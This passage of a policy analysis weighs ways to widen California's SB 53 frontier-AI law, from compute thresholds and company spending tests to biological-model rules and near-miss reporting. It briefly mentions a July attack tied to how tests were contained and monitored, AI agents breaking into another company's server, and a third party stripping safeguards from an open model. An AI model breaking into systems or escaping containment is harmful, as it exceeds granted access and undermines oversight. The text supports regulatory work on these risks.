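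The report's most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a state power to cap the practice, while an expert's comments in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) refer to a ban. Unlike SB 53, either measure would regulate an activity before it led to a listed harm.

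### Who would the state's proposals cover?

The published accounts don't make clear whether the report would change the scope test. The governor's announcement refers to standards "that all AI companies must follow", but UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. None of the recommendations that CalMatters lists changes the threshold of 10^26 operations or the revenue test.

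If "all AI companies" were taken literally, a two-person start-up would have to pay for independent testing, which can hardly be the intention. The legislature seems more likely to attach the new duties to the existing scope test. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters, but neither change would bring DeepSeek-V3 within the act.

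California's Department of Technology would then consider the question of scope in its yearly review, with its first recommendations to the legislature due by January 1, 2027. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

California's SB 53, as enacted, requires the department to consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and to consult academics, industry, the open-source community and governments. The department must also consider whether companies can tell before training that the act will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

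These criteria favour a number that companies know in advance, such as training compute or research spending, over a test of dangerous capabilities. But outsiders can't easily check either number, and a private company doesn't have to publish its accounts.

Federal law could limit the department's choice, because the department must align its recommendation with any definition adopted by Congress or a federal agency, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a threshold of 10^26 operations combined with $100 million of spending on training in the past year. A similar federal law could move California towards a narrower scope test even if other evidence supported a wider one.

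### Lowering or updating the compute threshold

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover about 30 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, as well as GPT-5 if Epoch's estimate of its training compute is right. If the legislature kept the revenue test, most of the extra work would fall on large developers, which already have frameworks and testing staff. Smaller companies would have to publish basic facts and report incidents.

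This would still miss DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold low enough to include that model would cover many more developers and would have to be lowered again as training methods improved.

A law could instead require regular updates. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited scope but warns that its threshold will gradually stop matching the capability it was meant to capture. It cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 4.4 years, roughly twice the time it takes at the threefold yearly rate used earlier.

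The regulator would have to decide whether the threshold should track a fixed level of ability or the largest training runs. Suppose it starts at 10^26. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 16 months, then to keep covering the same ability for two years, the regulator would lower the threshold by a factor of 2^(24/16), or about 2.8, to 3.5 × 10^25. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so to keep covering only those, the regulator would raise the threshold 25-fold, to 2.5 × 10^27, which is about 70 times the lowered threshold.

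SB 53's review is meant to keep the act focused on frontier models, which suggests a higher compute threshold. Orrick also describes the review as a way to stop the act from gradually covering too many companies. Raising the threshold would save small developers some work, but it would exempt models that are no less capable than when the act covered them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a regulator to review the threshold at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a workable definition based on capabilities. Until then, the group prefers a test that companies can apply to themselves. In its example, an invented start-up called Unicorn AI plans a training run at four times the compute threshold and spent well over $100 million on training the year before, so its own engineers and lawyers can see that the law covers it. Frequent updates to the threshold would reduce that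 certainty, since a training run can take months to plan.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Another change would be to select companies by how much advanced AI research they do, instead of selecting models by training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative.

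SB 53's revenue test doesn't make it a company-based law, because the duties it triggers still concern frontier models. Under a company-based law, a regulator could require OpenAI to assess GPT-5 without having to show how many operations went into training it. A company that had raised billions but sold nothing would also be covered if it spent enough on research.

One argument for this approach is that training compute is becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute used on a failed run that it restarts from an earlier point, or on an experimental technique that doesn't make the model more capable. If a deployed model keeps learning from its users, all the compute it uses might count as training compute. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer could choose its methods to stay just below a threshold.

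They also point to dangers that don't come from any one model. Somebody might steal an algorithm that would let another country train a powerful model of its own. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased parameters, but has no equally specific requirement for algorithms. Two models could also be more dangerous together, for example if a capable agent used a weaker model that could provide instructions for making a pathogen.

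Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because one that leaves the factory safe usually stays safe, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing it badly. The comparison fits the July attack well because the danger came partly from how OpenAI contained and monitored its tests.

Regulating companies rather than models works less well for open-weight models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the danger depends on what other people do with them. A spending test would also miss a company that built a capable model cheaply or distilled one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies to change much more slowly than the leading models, which is probably true of the richest few. But the California Report's warning about companies like DeepSeek applies here too.

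The burden would fall on perhaps five to ten American companies, by one count of those building the most advanced systems. Having so few companies to oversee would help a regulator with few technical staff. But a company near the limit could try to classify its spending as something other than AI research, and officials would need access to its accounts to check.

A law could combine several company criteria. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists criteria including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also has a separate capability requirement. Using more criteria makes the scope test harder to avoid but also harder to apply, and a high valuation may reflect investors' hopes more than what the company has built.

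### A separate test for biological models

A law could close the gap Epoch AI found if it adapted the 2023 federal threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models to count only the operations spent on biological data, whatever their share of the total. It would also have to drop SB 53's requirement that a model be general.

This would cover Evo 2 and ESM3, but it could miss smaller models trained on more dangerous data. A better rule might apply to any tool above a low minimum size that was trained on sequences from viruses that infect people. It would give developers a reason to leave those sequences out, which is usually cheaper than testing the finished model.

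Vaccine researchers would bear much of the burden, because they need the same data. Many work at universities and have no compliance staff, so requiring a short assessment before release would be easier to justify than imposing duties as heavy as those SB 53 places on large developers. The rule could still fail if somebody downloaded a model trained without the dangerous data and then trained it further on that data.

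### Designating dangerous models

The law could also let officials extend it to any model that evidence showed to be dangerous. Unlike the EU's designation power, a California version could cover specialised models and models well behind the frontier, as long as they could materially contribute to a listed harm.

Designation would burden few companies, because officials would act only on evidence. But such a rule gives developers a reason not to look for evidence, as Ball and Ramakrishnan object, so officials would need their own testers, or reports from outside researchers and employees. The November report's proposal to protect contractors and former employees who report dangers would help a little.

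Designation could also come too late. Officials could designate a closed model and require safeguards within days, but thousands of people might have copied an open-weight model by the time officials had tested it. Designation could impose duties that a start-up had no way to foresee, so the law would need a notice period and a right of appeal, which would slow the process further.

### Inference compute

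If a legislature also counted the computing power used to run a model toward the threshold, the total would mostly reflect how much people use the model. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. At a billion such answers a day, it would reach 10^26 operations in 500 days, even if every answer were harmless.

A limit on each user wouldn't work well either. Someone planning an attack might want 5,000 answers of 100,000 tokens each, which would take about 10^20 operations, or $100 of computing at the price used earlier. A limit low enough to catch this person would also catch an ordinary programmer who leaves an agent working overnight.

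It makes more sense to deal with inference compute when testing a model. The law could require developers to test each covered model with as much inference compute as a determined attacker could afford. It could also require them to repeat the tests if that amount rose sharply, much as the EU's Code does. This would make the tests more expensive, but it wouldn't bring smaller models under the law.

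### Controls outside the model

Screening synthetic DNA orders works regardless of which model the customer used. If someone designs a dangerous virus with an open tool, or without AI, the company making the DNA may still recognise the sequence and refuse the order. Screening therefore covers biological models that use too little compute to be caught by any reasonable threshold. DNA companies and their customers bear the costs.

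Even if companies making 90% of all synthetic DNA screened their orders, an informed attacker would use one of the others, so a screening rule has to cover nearly every company. The attacker might also split an order between companies or redesign the sequence to look harmless, which Microsoft's researchers showed is possible. Screening does nothing about cyberattacks, for which the nearest equivalent is fixing vulnerable software before attackers find it.

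### Six cases

The table shows SB 53 with each repair added separately. The first two models belong to a large developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI research. The open-weight model comes from a company that spends $300 million, and the biological model comes from a small nonprofit laboratory. In the fifth case, someone uses 10^20 operations to remove the safeguards from an open model trained with 2 × 10^26. In the last case, agents based on the first model break into another company's server but hurt nobody.

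For the first five cases, the table shows whether anyone must assess the model for catastrophic risk. For the last, it shows whether the developer must report the event.

| Case | SB 53 now | Threshold of 10^25 | Biological data test | Designation | Company spending test | Near-miss reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large developer's model, 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | If officials find the danger | Yes | No |
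| Open-weight model, 4 × 10^24 | No | No | No | If officials find the danger | No | No |
| Biological model, 2 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes, if trained on the listed data | If officials find the danger | No | No |
| Third party's fine-tune | No | No | No | If officials find the danger and the person | No | No |
| Agent near-miss | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

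Near-miss reporting looks like the most worthwhile change, since it adds little work for companies and covers a kind of event that has already happened. A lower compute threshold or a spending test would work equally well to cover the model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The lower threshold is easier to add to SB 53, but the spending test would stay effective longer if training methods keep improving.

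The table doesn't include a fix for the third party's fine-tune. The legislature could add SB 1047's duty to test, before release, for the effects of later modifications, which would avoid having to find everyone who downloads a copy. The drawback is that some developers would decide not to publish their parameters.

Only designation would cover the open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, and it would probably come after release. A compute threshold low enough to require testing before release would also make small developers pay to test many harmless models, at $500,000 each in the earlier screening example. Cheaper reliable tests would help more here than another change to the definitions.
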